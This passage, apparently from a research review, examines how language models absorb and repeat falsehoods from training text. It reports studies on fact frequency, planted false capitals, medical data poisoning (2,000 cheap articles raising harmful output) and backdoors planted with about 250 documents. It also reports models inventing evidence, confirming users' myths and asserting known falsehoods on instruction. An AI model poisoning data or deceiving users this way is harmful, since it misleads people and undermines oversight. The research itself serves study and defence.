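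They then repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, to make the models overconfident about those examples. This cut false statements by up to 40%. It worked in six of the eight set-ups they tried with larger language models. All the repeated examples were true, but the method doesn't depend on that, so repeating a false statement should make a model overconfident about it too.

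### How often must a claim appear?

A model usually has to see a claim many times before it can repeat it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo-7B, a model with a public training corpus, at many points during its pretraining. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mention both halves of each fact, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of this count correlated strongly with the probability that the model recalled the fact (r = 0.93).

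The link between how many documents contained a fact and whether the model knew it was already strong after about 125 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the training studied. In English, the rule that the model knows a fact if it appears in at least 108 documents was right 82% of the time. In other languages, the model knew some facts despite their rarity, mostly because it had learned them from English text.

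A correlation can't show that frequency was the cause, because common facts may also be easier to learn for other reasons. Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added made-up facts to the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so occurrences of a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. Up to that point, each doubling of the number of occurrences brought a roughly equal gain.

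How often a fact appears in the training data does not fully determine whether a model learns and retains it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks what models learn and forget from one stage of pretraining to the next. Models sometimes forgot facts that had occurred more than 1,000 times in a stage, and they learned some facts that had occurred ten times or fewer.

For scholarly references, the size of the model matters as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed and were relevant. They fitted a formula to 16 of the models, using the number of parameters P and the number S of scholarly works on the topic:

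quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from zero to one. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. Under the formula, ten times as much literature on a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model. S is only a stand-in for how often the training text covers the topic. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. His co-authors tested the service against human judgements, which it matched in 94% of cases.

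All of these studies measured how well models recall true facts, or invented facts that nothing in the text contradicted. None of them counted how often rival versions of the same fact appeared. The OLMo count could even mislead when a fact is disputed, since an article that denies Edison invented the light bulb also mentions both Edison and the light bulb. The studies are still relevant to false claims, because the loss does not distinguish true text from false. They suggest that a model may hardly learn a falsehood that appears a dozen times, but is much more likely to learn one that appears several hundred times. The same applies to corrections, so if 300 papers repeat an error and three correct it, the model may learn the error well without learning the correction at all.

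### What moves a model away from the shares

Three things can move a model's answers away from the overall shares: cues in the context, consistency with other knowledge, and limited capacity.

#### Cues in the context

Suppose that 80 of 100 texts are ordinary research papers, 60 of which state a falsehood, and the other 20 are articles about scientific myths that give the correct version. A model that can recognise the two kinds of text should give the falsehood a probability of 75% in a research paper and close to zero in an article about myths. Its average loss is then 0.45, compared with 0.67 if it gives the falsehood a probability of 60% in every text, so training rewards it for learning the difference.

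The same model can then state the truth in one conversation and the falsehood in another. A question about whether something is a myth resembles an article about myths, so the model is more likely to answer with the truth. When a user asks for an introduction to a research paper, the model is more likely to give the version that introductions usually contain. The falsehood's overall share of 60% may not apply in either case.

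The wording of a prompt affects which version a model produces. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained existing models on two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 invented people. On average, the models gave the two versions nearly equal probabilities, such as 43% and 41%, as frequency matching predicts. Yet for about half to two thirds of the people, depending on the model, rewording the prompt changed which version was more probable.

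*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a related effect in 31 models. When a prompt contradicted what the models had learned in training, they were generally more likely to keep to the memorised answer if the fact was common in their training text. The phrasing of the question could change this substantially, and even unrelated prose in the prompt had an effect.

#### Consistency with other knowledge

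A falsehood may also conflict with other text in the corpus. Learning a general rule that predicts thousands of sentences makes a model less likely to produce some false claims, even where those claims are common. Krestnikov found a hint of this when he added checks from other areas of mathematics to problems with coherent errors. The correct solution then won 71% of pairs in the smallest models and 61% in the largest, compared with 47% and 51% without the checks. He did not measure the probability shares in this test, and only two of the models were large, so the result is suggestive at best.

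Training would protect some scholarly claims from error much better than others, depending on how much other text contradicts the error. The claim that addiction is rare among patients on opioids conflicts with a large literature on addiction. An error in the title, date or page number of an obscure paper contradicts little other text, so a model has little besides frequency to go on. Similarly, the existence of the imaginary doctor O. Uplavici contradicted nothing that most readers knew about medicine.

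#### Limited capacity

A model has a limited number of parameters, so it cannot store everything in its corpus. It tends to keep common facts and lose rarer ones. In the study by Smith and colleagues, the papers that the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, had learned little more than templates. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

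Smith and colleagues attribute this to interference. A model with more facts than it has room for must store them in overlapping patterns, so each fact adds noise to the others, and only those that occur often enough stand out. They did not themselves vary how often facts occur, so the explanation is unproven. They also cite research on "knowledge overshadowing", in which a common fact suppresses a related but rarer one.

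A model with limited capacity is less likely to learn corrections that appear in only a few texts. If a falsehood outnumbers its correction by nine to one in the training corpus, a small model may fail to learn the correction at all and assign the falsehood a probability above 90%. A larger model has more room for both versions, which should reduce its errors about rare facts but won't remove a consensus error. When the context doesn't indicate which version comes next, the larger model still minimises its loss by assigning the falsehood a probability of 90%.

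## What happens when false statements are added to training text?

A trained model usually gives the right answer when asked for the capital of France. Researchers can test how easily that answer changes by training the model further on text that names another city. Small models trained this way become more likely to give the false answer than the true one once the false answer appears clearly more often in the text. But they often don't use the false answer in tasks that involve the same fact in a different way.

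Most of these experiments use continued pretraining and share a design. The researchers write many sentences that state a fact correctly, then a matching set that replaces the fact with one false alternative. They train copies of the same model on different mixtures of the two sets and compare the results. One copy must be trained only on true sentences, because further training changes a model even when the text is true. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model with nine billion parameters on statements that the capital of Spain is Beijing. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 77.4% to 73.0%. Training a copy on statements that the capital is Madrid lowered the score to 73.3%, so the falsehood had almost no effect on the score.

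### How large a share changes the answer?

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) paired well-established facts with plausible falsehoods. For example, they paired the fact that the rubber object in hockey is a puck with the claim that it is a ball. They wrote both versions in the styles of encyclopedias, news reports, social media, forums and academic papers. They then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 such facts.

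| Share of statements that were false | Share of answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

Between a quarter and a third of answers typically matched neither version, and that proportion changed little as the false share rose, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for false shares of 50–100%, but the results show it only at 90% and above. Churina and colleagues tested no false shares between 50% and 90%, so the tipping point could be anywhere in that range.

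When half of the new text gave the false version, a model that simply matched that text would be equally likely to give the true and false versions. These models still favoured the true version, probably because they had already learned it in pretraining.

Model size made little difference, but the particular fact did, and the same few questions were among the most or least resistant across models. Models shifted further on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones. This is surprising, since a model should have learned common facts best, and Churina and colleagues did not test why it happened.

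Models often switched to the false answer abruptly after a long period without change. When the text contained only false statements, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Some of the abruptness may come from the measurement, because a preference between two answers flips when one probability overtakes the other, even if both have been changing gradually.

Early in training, models could defend the false answers coherently. One justified a wrong atomic number for helium by stating that helium has four protons, when it has two. After more training, the models kept the false answers, but their explanations became repetitive and fragmented. Their scores on a test of common sense also fell much further than those of models trained on text without the falsehoods. This broader damage makes the most heavily trained models a poor guide to how a normal chatbot would handle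 a falsehood.

### Which of two conflicting texts does a model follow?

The style of a text also affects how much a model learns from it. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people so that the model would have no prior information about them. They gave each person two conflicting sets of details, such as birth dates and employers, and described each set in five short biographies. One set might be written in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel. After training the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these biographies, they measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the details from each style.

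The model favoured the newspaper version in 63.9% of comparisons with novels and 60.7% with social media posts. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. Correctly spelled text won 59.5% of comparisons with misspelled text. The preference for newspapers was as strong when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just favouring text that resembled the test. In one model family, larger models preferred newspaper style more strongly than smaller ones.

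Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported the novel's version nine times as often as the newspaper's. The model then preferred the novel's version even for people with no supporting biographies. When the support was evenly split, it had almost no preference. A model can thus learn which kinds of sources to favor, and developers might be able to influence this.

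This preference may make models more likely to learn scholarly errors, because an error copied between journal articles appears in formal, well-edited prose, while the correction may be in a blog post. But the effect was modest even when both sides had the same number of texts, and it reversed when the less-preferred side had a large majority.

Two later studies examined documents supplied with a question instead of training text. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims from official records and social media accounts, and found that repeating a claim from one account could sway a model. Telling models to consider credibility and repetition reduced this bias but did not remove it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) varied how one source presented an estimate that conflicted with those of three others. In some cases, the source included statistics that its study design could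 not have produced.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Churina et al. and Li et al. mostly tested models by asking about the altered fact or comparing two statements of it. Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether models used the false fact in a game called Guess the Capital. In the version with the smallest models, the training text contained 465 true statements about the capital of each of 43 countries. For 11 of the countries, Tian and Rizoiu added as many as 1,000 statements naming a false capital. The control model received the same number of extra true statements instead.

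In the game, a board shows eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions without seeing the board. Each question asks whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. Since the rule never changes, any difference between two models' choices must come from their answers. The game never appears in training.

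After training on 1,000 false statements per fact, eight models ranked the false capital above the true one in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. The table gives averages over five training runs. The arrows compare models trained on true statements with those trained on false ones.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False card chosen in game | Correct card chosen in game |
|---|---|---|---|
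| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
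| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The rise in false choices was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, partly because the rule can correct any single wrong answer. The true and false capitals differ on four of the seven questions, and the false card usually wins only if at least three of those four answers favour it. But the gap existed before the rule was applied. On single questions that separated the two cities, the smallest model favoured the false side 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% for models trained on the truth. The direct test closely resembles the training sentences, so a model can learn to complete "The capital of France is" with "Berlin" without much change in how it answers other questions about France.

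Training on false statements also caused errors that had no obvious link to the falsehood. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but the share of questions on which it chose the false answer rose by only 10.3 points. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the rule can select a third city.

#### A correct answer can hide a change

With 500 false statements per fact instead of 1,000, the two smallest models still gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one on direct questions in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the correct card to the false one. In those cases, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one after truthful training, but only about 1.2 times as probable after false training.

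The wording of a question can also affect whether the falsehood appears. When Tian and Rizoiu asked one model for the currency used in Chile's capital, it correctly answered the Chilean peso. But when they told it to name the capital first, it gave the false capital, Berlin, and then answered the euro. They asked three models 231 questions of this kind. The models gave an answer based on the false city 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they gave only the answer.

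### The bushfire posts

Besides the artificial falsehoods about capitals, Tian and Rizoiu used one that had circulated on Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, which included cautions, and had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The posts misreported their source much as some papers did when they cited the 1980 opioid letter without mentioning its hospital setting.

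The researchers trained a small Qwen model on text that included 100 passages from the posts. These passages made up less than 2% of the training text. The researchers trained other copies of the model with corrected versions of the passages or with neutral text. They trained each version three times and used 12 prompts to ask for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

Models trained on the false posts claimed in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson. The same claim appeared in one of 36 answers after training on neutral text and in three of 36 after training on corrected posts. Thirteen of the 15 answers responded to prompts that never mentioned arson. Results varied between training runs, from two of 12 answers to eight of 12.

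Only seven of the 15 answers gave 183, and others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. To find out which part of the posts led to the claim, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that changed the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false arrest claims in seven of 12 answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in eight of 12 when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described charges rather than arrests produced no arrest claims, though five of 12 answers repeated the number.

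Claims can change as authors copy them. For example, 50 papers might make the same overstatement but give slightly different figures. A model trained on them could learn the overstatement, because it is consistent across the papers, but give varying figures when repeating it. Checking for one particular wrong figure would then miss most of the model's false answers.

As training continued, replies that gave 183 as the number of charges fell from 22 of 48 to three. But most of the replies that changed became 133, which is also far above 24. When the researchers applied thresholds of 50 and 100 to the replies, wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. The false posts can't fully explain the wrong decisions, because models trained on neutral text also often answered 133 and made 68 wrong decisions. Even the models trained on corrected posts made 48.

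### What did later truthful training repair?

The falsehood persisted when later training left it out. Tian and Rizoiu continued training some of the models on geography text that didn't mention the affected countries, and the number of answers beginning with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the correct capitals worked much better on direct questions. After the correction, models that had seen the false statements alongside true ones preferred the true capital in 163 of 165 comparisons, though by a smaller margin than models that had never seen the falsehood. Accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, but some of the control models also got worse, so the earlier falsehoods may not have caused the decline.

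Some models were trained on text in which false statements had completely replaced the true ones. After correction, these models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons, but their accuracy in the game fell to 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Control models given the same correction scored 88.4%.

The corrected models answered "true" to about half the questions whether or not that was right, so they seem to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question. They had not gone back to the false capitals, which they chose on only 25 of 825 boards. The finding comes from three training runs of one model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers tried other combinations of model and subject, but the control models in those played the game too poorly for a fair comparison. The experiment shows that a correct direct answer is weak evidence of a full repair,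 but it does not show that such damage is common.

### Small shares of medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, trained models from scratch on text with false medical articles mixed in throughout. According to their supplement, models with 1.3 billion parameters were trained on 31 billion tokens, and models with four billion parameters on 105 billion. In the main experiments, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the text. The team then prompted the models with phrases such as a medical term followed by "risks", and reviewers judged whether the passages they generated could harm a patient.

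Much smaller shares also had an effect. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the team's finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The 2,000 articles this took cost five dollars to generate. Ars Technica's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* (2025) reports that more than 7% of answers were harmful at this 0.001% share, and more than 10% at 0.01%. The altered models did as well as the others on five medical benchmarks, and neither instruction tuning nor retrieval fixed the problem.

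At the lowest share of false text, more than nine answers in ten were still not harmful, and models trained without the false articles also produced some harmful passages. These figures therefore don't show that 2,000 articles made the models reject the medical consensus on vaccines. The team generated answers by sampling, so one would expect a moderate rise in harmful answers if the false articles were a minority of the text on vaccines. Reviewers checked for harm of any kind, not whether a model repeated one particular claim. The study is good evidence that a small amount of false text can affect a model, but it doesn't show when a falsehood becomes the usual answer.

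### Does the number of copies matter, or their share?

The medical team estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. The estimate assumes that the false text must keep the same share of the corpus, so 20 times as much training text needs 20 times as many articles.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found, however, that the success of a different kind of attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the training text. They planted a backdoor, a hidden response that a model gives only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model they trained from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had more than 20 times as much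 clean text as the smallest.

Nothing else in the corpus shows what should follow a backdoor's trigger phrase, however, whereas true statements about a capital contradict a false one. Tian and Rizoiu's results for their smallest model suggest that the proportion of false statements matters a great deal. When 100 false statements joined 465 true ones, they made up 18% of the statements about that capital, and the model's average preference for the false city was 17%. With 1,000 false statements, the share was 68% and the preference 61%. The measure compares only two cities and averages over tokens, so it isn't a true probability, but the figures are close to what frequency matching predicts.

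The direct answers were more extreme, as happens with greedy decoding. With 500 false statements and 465 true ones (52% false), the two smallest models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000 false statements, they always preferred it. In a separate run with fewer false statements, the probability that the smallest model would begin its answer with the false capital rose from 0.7% to 12.8%, but the model never gave that capital as its answer.

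Fewer copies may be enough to make a model prefer a false statement when the training text contains no true ones about the same fact. In other experiments by Tian and Rizoiu, Llama and Gemma models preferred all 12 false capitals after training on 128 false statements per fact and no true ones. Those models were larger and were trained at a higher learning rate, which made each example change them more, so the comparison with the smaller models is only suggestive.

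None of these experiments cleanly separates the effect of the number of false statements about a disputed fact from the effect of their share. Tian and Rizoiu kept the number of true statements constant, so adding false ones raised both their number and their share. Churina and colleagues kept the total constant, so each added false statement replaced a true one. Most likely, the number of copies determines whether a model learns a claim at all, and the share among texts on the same point determines which version it prefers. If so, adding texts that give the correct version would dilute a copied error, while adding billions of pages on other subjects would do little.

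### How closely do these experiments resemble copied errors?

In ordinary pretraining, copies of a scholarly error are scattered through the corpus. If 300 papers each use 30 tokens to state a false claim, those tokens make up less than a billionth of a ten-trillion-token corpus. But in the capital experiments with 500 or 1,000 false statements per fact, false text made up 21–35% of the tokens, and Churina and colleagues trained only on their chosen facts.

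This concentration probably makes a falsehood look easier to plant than it would be in practice. The model trains on the planted statements last, often in a few fixed sentence patterns and with little other text mixed in. The learning rate in *Layer of Truth* was also at least 20 times the rate in the capital study's main experiments with small Qwen models. The exact tipping points therefore probably depend on the training method.

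In most of these experiments, though, the models had already learned the truth, so the false text had to overturn it. A model has usually learned nothing beforehand about an obscure scholarly point, so the copied error may be the first version it is trained on. *Formality is Favored* comes closer to this situation because it uses invented people. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to real text, and they didn't repeat the experiment in pretraining.

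Developers normally do post-training last, but in the capital study researchers trained several models on the planted falsehoods after post-training. Tian and Rizoiu cite earlier work in which some effects of planted text survived later post-training, but they did not test this in their own main experiments.

Experiments that train models from scratch avoid the problem of late exposure. The medical and backdoor studies spread false or malicious text through pretraining and found lasting effects even when it made up a tiny share of the corpus. Krestnikov's small models, trained from scratch on mathematics, showed no general tendency to reject a consistent error. The medical study most resembles the case of copied citations, but its false articles probably made many different claims. A copied error repeats one claim across hundreds of papers, which should make it easier for a model to learn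 than the same amount of varied misinformation.

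## Do current models still repeat popular falsehoods?

Most experiments with planted text used small models and facts that researchers had altered. Commercial chatbots learned real myths along with their refutations, and they now reject most famous misconceptions when someone asks directly whether one is true. They do much worse when a question assumes the misconception is true.

### Questions that assume something false

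Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims, many of them false, into questions and writing requests. They used five versions of each claim, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. They tested six models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran both with full reasoning, in which it works through a problem in writing before answering, and with little or no reasoning.

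With reasoning, the models failed to dispute 26–42% of the false claims on average across the five versions, and 37–70% in the most insistent version. Reasoning improved accuracy on false claims by only 2 to 13 percentage points.

These percentages don't show how often models repeat popular myths. About four fifths of the claims came from a game that rewarded players for writing deceptive statements based on Wikipedia articles, so most of those claims are probably not widely believed. A noncommittal response to a false claim also counted as a failure. A model that writes a one-sided article on request may still have learned that the claim is false. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the models had selected supporting facts, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained invented evidence,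 almost always when the user had asked for an article.

Some later models do slightly better. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 80.0% on a test of honesty about false premises, compared with 76.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. But in September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some circumstances, it was more likely to follow a developer's instruction to assert something it knew to be false. Such answers are not evidence that the model learned a falsehood from its training text.

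*Cancer-Myth* (2025) contains 585 questions of the kind cancer patients ask, each based on an assumption that experts had confirmed was false. None of the tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corrected the assumption more than 30% of the time. The researchers designed the questions to be difficult, so the result shows that such failures happen, but not how often they happen with patients' own questions.

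### One myth, asked about in two ways

Teachers in many countries believe that pupils learn better when taught in their preferred "learning style", such as visual or auditory, but research has repeatedly found no such benefit. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 on this and 19 other false beliefs about the brain and learning.

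When the researchers asked whether each statement was correct, the models were wrong 26–27% of the time. In most earlier surveys, teachers were wrong on 40–60% of such statements. When the researchers instead made requests that a teacher who believed a myth might make, such as asking for teaching ideas for "my visual learners", the models failed to point out the misconception in 51–66% of their answers.

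Asking the models to rely on scientific evidence helped only a little. Asking them to correct unsupported assumptions reduced the failures to 14–24%, which shows that they could often recognise the myth but did not mention it unprompted. However, all the teachers' questions contained a false assumption, so the study could not show whether the same request makes models object to true assumptions, which is a real risk. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking assumptions poorly makes a model worse at answering questions in general.

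Richter and colleagues attribute the failures to sycophancy. But the wording of the questions could also cause them, because a request for teaching ideas resembles teaching materials, many of which assume that visual learners exist. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the teachers' questions changed both the user's apparent belief and the kind of text.

Models can also act on information they have just called unreliable. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices requesting things like payments, passwords or schedule changes. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action for 27–99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. The notices came from fictional organisations, so the study doesn't test popular myths, but it is another reason not to rely only on true-or-false questions.

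### Fifty psychological myths

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) tested four models on 50 myths from a 2009 book on popular psychology, including the claims that we use only 10% of our brains, that lie detectors work accurately and that handwriting reveals personality. They asked each model to answer "true" or "false" for each myth and then explain its answer. They also had models write passages for and against each myth, and repeated the question with one of these passages attached.

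| Model | Myths endorsed, neutral question | With a passage against the myth | With a passage for the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 22% | 0% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 8% | 41% |

Koopman and Zuccon give human rates of 63% and 51%, and cite an older survey of 829 people that found 43%. All three are well above GPT-4o's 24%.

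The comparison may overstate the models' accuracy. All 50 statements count as false and the test included no true ones, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. Some of the myths are also debatable. A model that agrees that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm, for example, has not necessarily made a mistake.

The number of myths the models endorsed varied considerably with the user's stated belief. It was generally highest when the prompt began with "I truly believe" and lowest when it began with "I'm very sceptical of". Someone who already believes a myth is therefore more likely to have it confirmed.

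Koopman and Zuccon also tested retrieval by giving the models one passage from a general collection of web text with each question. Llama 4 then endorsed none of the myths, down from 8%. Some other models improved only slightly, and Gemini's rate rose from 8% to 10%, a difference of one myth. The user's stated belief influenced the models much less when they also had a passage.

The passages for and against the myths show how easily a model's answer can change. Koopman and Zuccon conclude that the models had learned both sides, since they could argue for either. This is plausible, but a fluent model can probably also argue persuasively against a true statement, and the researchers did not test this. For eight of the myths, they had to reword the request to get a supporting passage.

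Koopman and Zuccon don't claim to know why the models endorsed so few myths. The training text may have contained more refutations than endorsements, but most developers don't disclose their data. They also mention that the low rate of endorsement might emerge in some other way during training, and that companies take care over training data and safety. They suggest investigating the cause by training a model on text with a known balance of supporting and refuting passages.

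*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) compared 178 people in Spain with versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025 on statements about autism, and reported that people made fewer errors than the models (36.2% against 44.8%). But in its results for individual statements, people agreed with the myths only about 22% of the time on average and rejected the true statements about 27% of the time, so their overall error rate can't be 36.2%. A lower human rate would widen the gap, but the models' rate may have the same problem, and the paper doesn't list the models' answers to each statement. The study is therefore weak evidence about who does better.

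### When larger models did worse

The best-known test of the idea that models repeat falsehoods because people write them is TruthfulQA, from 2021. Lin and colleagues wrote its 817 questions so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a misconception. With the most helpful prompt, the largest GPT-3 model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant who had internet access. With the standard prompt, larger models were less truthful than smaller ones, a pattern that Lin and colleagues called inverse scaling. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest said it would bring seven years of bad luck.

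That example also shows a complication. TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it avoids saying anything false, so "I have no comment" passes. Smaller models often said nothing useful, and their advantage disappears if answers also have to be informative:

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |
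| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 18.2% |

However, vague answers can't explain the whole pattern. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice task, where they couldn't avoid the question, although no model did significantly better than chance.

Lin and colleagues checked whether the questions exploited quirks of GPT-3. They had discarded draft questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which put that model at a disadvantage. But the decline also appeared on the 380 unfiltered questions and in the GPT-Neo and GPT-J family. They then changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions did not explain the decline. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference.

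These controls make imitation a likely cause of many of the false answers. They don't prove that imitation caused any particular answer, because Lin and colleagues did not count how often the training text stated each falsehood. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions might exploit some other weakness in the models, related to the questions' meaning instead of their form.

#### The trend reversed

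Inverse scaling did not persist in newer models. Lin and colleagues added results for several of them to their paper, including Gopher and InstructGPT. Gopher is a 280-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered its training data more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources, and InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained on people's preferences. In both families, and in one from Anthropic, the largest models were better at choosing the true answer than somewhat smaller ones.

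Scores improved very slowly as models grew. If the trend continued in a straight line, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for people. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice and warned that three data points per model were too few for a firm forecast. Other changes made more difference than size. WebGPT, the best of the newer models, could search the web.

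The most useful comparison is Anthropic's model, which its developers trained to behave as if it always had a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without this training, larger versions did worse than smaller ones, as with GPT-3. The training taught the model no facts about mirrors or knuckles, so the larger versions must already have learned enough to give better answers. It probably changed the kind of text the model imitated, from casual writing to something closer to a careful reference work.

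Gopher's results show that post-training can't be the only factor, because Gopher was trained only to predict text. Its filtered training data may have contained fewer myths or more refutations, but the comparison with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of the data, since the models differed in other ways.

### What a TruthfulQA score can still show

Developers still report TruthfulQA scores, usually from a multiple-choice version. Models could do well on the original multiple-choice version by using tricks such as picking the odd one out. In 2025, Lin's team replaced it with a version that gives one true and one false answer for each of 790 questions. Models now come close to the human score on this version.

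Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, showed that a program can often pick the true answer without seeing the question or knowing anything about the subject. Their program used six surface features of the answers:

- the number of negative words
- whether the answer begins with a negative
- the share of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average word length
- the variety of words

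It chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of negative words was the most useful clue, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. For example, the true answer to the question about cracking your knuckles begins with "Nothing in particular happens", while the false one is that you may develop arthritis. Namjoo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a small language model trained only on the answers reached 83%.

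They then removed the pairs that most gave away the answer, leaving 476 on which the same program was right only 52.2% of the time. The ranking of 14 openly available models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.915 between the full and reduced sets. This is reassuring for comparisons between models, but most of the 14 were small, and some were years old. A negative answer is often the natural reply to a question about a myth, so removing those pairs may also discard some fair questions.

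The surface clues don't undermine the main 2021 results, in which people judged full-sentence answers that the models had written. But they make a high score on the paired version hard to interpret, because the model may have learned either that the myth is false or that true answers in this test tend to sound sceptical.

A model may also have seen the TruthfulQA questions and answers, because they have been online since 2021. The reduced set comes from the same public questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, a 2026 paper on benchmark contamination, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on law questions and by the same amount on ethics questions when the researchers reworded them. They used other benchmarks, so the drop on TruthfulQA may be a different size. A high TruthfulQA score is weak evidence that a model would reject a falsehood that isn't in any benchmark,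 but a low score is still a sign that something is wrong, because the myths are so well documented.

### Famous myths and obscure errors

A falsehood can be popular among people without being a consensus error in text. Many people believe that we use only 10% of our brains, but those who write about the claim at any length often do so to debunk it. A model trained on these texts may see more refutations than endorsements, so frequency matching would produce the correct answer. By contrast, few people have heard of a wrong date that 60 papers have copied from one another, and there may be no refutation of it anywhere.

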